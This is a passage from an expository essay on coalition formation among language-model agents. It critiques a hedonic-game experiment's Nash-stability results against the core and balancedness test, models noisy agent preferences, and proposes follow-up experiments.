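*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* is the largest relevant experiment with language models. It uses a hedonic game, in which agents divide into teams and each agent's preferences depend only on who is in its own team. There are no side payments. The six agents were two copies each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all early-2024 models that are now several generations old. In each of 2,400 episodes, the agents received a question requiring mathematics, factual knowledge or logic, and took turns deciding whether to stay in their team, join another or work alone.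 An episode ended when no agent chose to move, or after 30 rounds.

The paper's prompting protocol, Coalition-of-Thought (CoalT), has an agent compare two teams in five steps: list the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each team would do, estimate the effort of coordinating, and state a preference. The outcome was Nash-stable (no single agent wanted to move) in 73.2% of episodes with CoalT, compared with 58.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 41.8% when agents were asked directly. With CoalT, the rate fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. All-Claude and all-GPT-4 teams were more stable than mixed ones, but mixed teams answered more questions correctly.

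None of these rates measures core stability, because Nash stability considers only moves by single agents, who can join a team without its consent. Suppose four robots work in two pairs, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and robots 1 and 3 would both rather work with each other. If nobody wants to be the third member of a team, this division is Nash-stable, but robots 1 and 3 can block it. The paper also gives an example of the reverse, in which a strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one earns 0.25, while together they earn 0.63 and split it equally. No division is Nash-stable, because the weak agent wants to join the strong one when they work apart, and the strong agent wants to leave when they work together. Working apart is still in the core, because the strong agent would never agree to form the pair.

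The 73.2% is also based on the models' stated preferences rather than their payoffs. A team's worth was the average, over the three skills, of its best member's score, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a team of k agents, and the members shared it equally. With the skill scores in the paper, each agent gets between 0.51 and 0.57 alone. The best pair gets 0.38, or 0.19 each, and all six together get −0.78. Every agent therefore does best alone, and six teams of one are the only stable division, in either sense. But the agents formed 2.8 teams on average. If 73% of episodes had ended with everyone alone, the average would have been above 4. Most of the outcomes the paper counts as stable must therefore be unstable under its own payoffs, and they lasted because the models estimated the gain from leaving incorrectly.

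This game passes the balancedness test because the most the six agents can earn under any arrangement, 3.29, is what they earn when each works alone. The models mostly did not reach that stable agreement.

### When agents are inconsistent

The core assumes that each agent has one fixed ranking of outcomes. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* estimates how far its models departed from this assumption. When asked to compare the same two teams again, the models gave the same answer 64% of the time with a direct question and 86% with CoalT. Their choices became unreliable when the payoffs differed by less than about 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3. Many of the payoff differences that mattered in the game were smaller than these thresholds.

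The paper argues that consistency matters more for stability than judging payoffs correctly, but its evidence can't separate the two. Consistency and accuracy were almost perfectly correlated across the five prompting methods it compares, so either could explain the change in stability. The distinction matters to an operator because an agent that is consistently wrong will stay in a bad agreement until the operator upgrades it to a better model, and then it may leave.

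The paper's model of noisy choice shows what inconsistency does to a core prediction. If an option is better by d, an agent picks it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/ε)),

where ε measures how noisy its judgement is. Suppose an agreement is stable, and any agent that left with a partner would lose exactly ε. Each agent then wrongly favours leaving with a probability of 27%, and both members of a pair do so with a probability of about 7%. If all these judgements are independent, three agents have a 20% chance that at least one of the three pairs wants to leave. Ten agents have 45 pairs, and the chance is 97%. The agreement is in the core, and it would probably not survive one round of questions.

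A wider margin solves most of this problem. If each agent would lose 4ε by leaving, the chance with ten agents drops to about 1.4%. An operator of noisy agents should therefore look for an agreement under which every coalition would clearly lose by leaving, and treat a game that barely passes the test much like one that barely fails. The students in Tokyo behaved similarly near a margin of zero, though perhaps for different reasons.

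Noise can also keep an unstable agreement in place. If two agents would each gain very little by leaving, each favours leaving only about half the time, so both do in about one comparison out of four. The agreement may last for a while, but the chance that it survives falls each time the agents reconsider it. Deposits or other commitment devices can help by making a passing error less likely to cause a departure.

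If an agent's answers depend on how a question is worded, it may prefer team X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Even a single agent with such preferences has no option that it would always keep. The teams' worths also become hard to measure. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) reports that standard truthful auctions fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on the prompt. Such auctions reward bidders for revealing their true value, and these agents have no single value to reveal. CoalT's instructions to consider coordination costs and their own share of the team's earnings may also have given the models a preference that they did not have before.

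Errors in the worths also affect whoever assigns agents to teams. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* tests a simple assignment rule that achieved 99.5% of the best possible value in the main simulation. The rule achieved as little as 66% when its estimates were noisy or when returns no longer diminished with team size.

### How to try the balancedness test on AI agents

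None of these studies runs the balancedness test on AI agents and then checks what the agents do. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* describes some related work. Shapley-Coop has language models estimate what each contributed to a joint task and share the reward accordingly. DAO-Agent defines a worth for every coalition of language-model agents and uses these worths to pay the agents. Both take the full team as given. The test would take seconds to run on a table of worths like DAO-Agent's, but checking its prediction would also require a bargaining stage in which agents can leave, which neither system has.

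Shinoda and Funaki's design would be a good starting point, since their data, instructions and code are public and provide a human benchmark. Three current models would bargain over 120 points with binding offers. *The Online Coalition Game* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2022) provides open-source software for coalition experiments, which researchers could adapt to let models play against one another or people. A waiting period before anyone can accept an offer, like Shinoda and Funaki's 15 seconds, would stop the fastest model from closing every deal.

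An experiment on the theorem's threshold should compare games that differ as little as possible on either side of it. If AB is worth 100 and AC is worth 90, the game passes the test exactly when BC is worth at most 50. Running it with BC at 30, 40, 48, 52, 60 and 70 would show whether behaviour changes abruptly between 48 and 52 or gradually. A gradual change would mean that a game's distance from the threshold predicts behaviour better than whether it passes. Detecting a rise in grand coalitions from 25% to 35% takes about 330 groups per game, which is expensive with students but cheap with software. However, 330 runs of the same model provide evidence only about that model, so the experiment needs several models, in both uniform and mixed groups.

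A second part could test, with and without payments, the two variants of the three-agent game in which the TU test gives the wrong answer for agents who can't pay one another. In version 2, where staying in the start state pays each agent 1, a stable agreement exists only without payments. In version 3, where all three together can reach a state that pays (5, 0, 0), a stable agreement exists only with payments. A payment channel should therefore make agreements less durable in version 2 and more durable in version 3. If it has the same effect in both, the models are reacting to the channel itself, and the core explains little of their behavior.

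The researchers would first have to measure the models' preferences. Students are paid for the points they earn, but a model is only instructed to earn them, and its training may also have taught it to be fair. Each model should first choose, without bargaining, between options such as 40 points for each of three agents, or 45 each for itself and a second agent and nothing for the third. If a model always picks the equal split, the table of worths does not describe the game it is playing, and the test has to use its actual preferences. Repeating these choices with new wording and with the players' names swapped would also give an estimate of ε for each model, which would predict how wide a margin its agreements need. The games should use new numbers because the published ones may be in the models' training data.

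The last step would be to replace the invented worths with ones measured by having every coalition do real work. Errors in these measurements would add up. If each pair's worth and v(N) have independent standard errors of s, the margin in a three-agent game has a standard error of about 1.3s. If the measured margin is within about 2.6s of zero, researchers could not tell whether the agents have a stable agreement.
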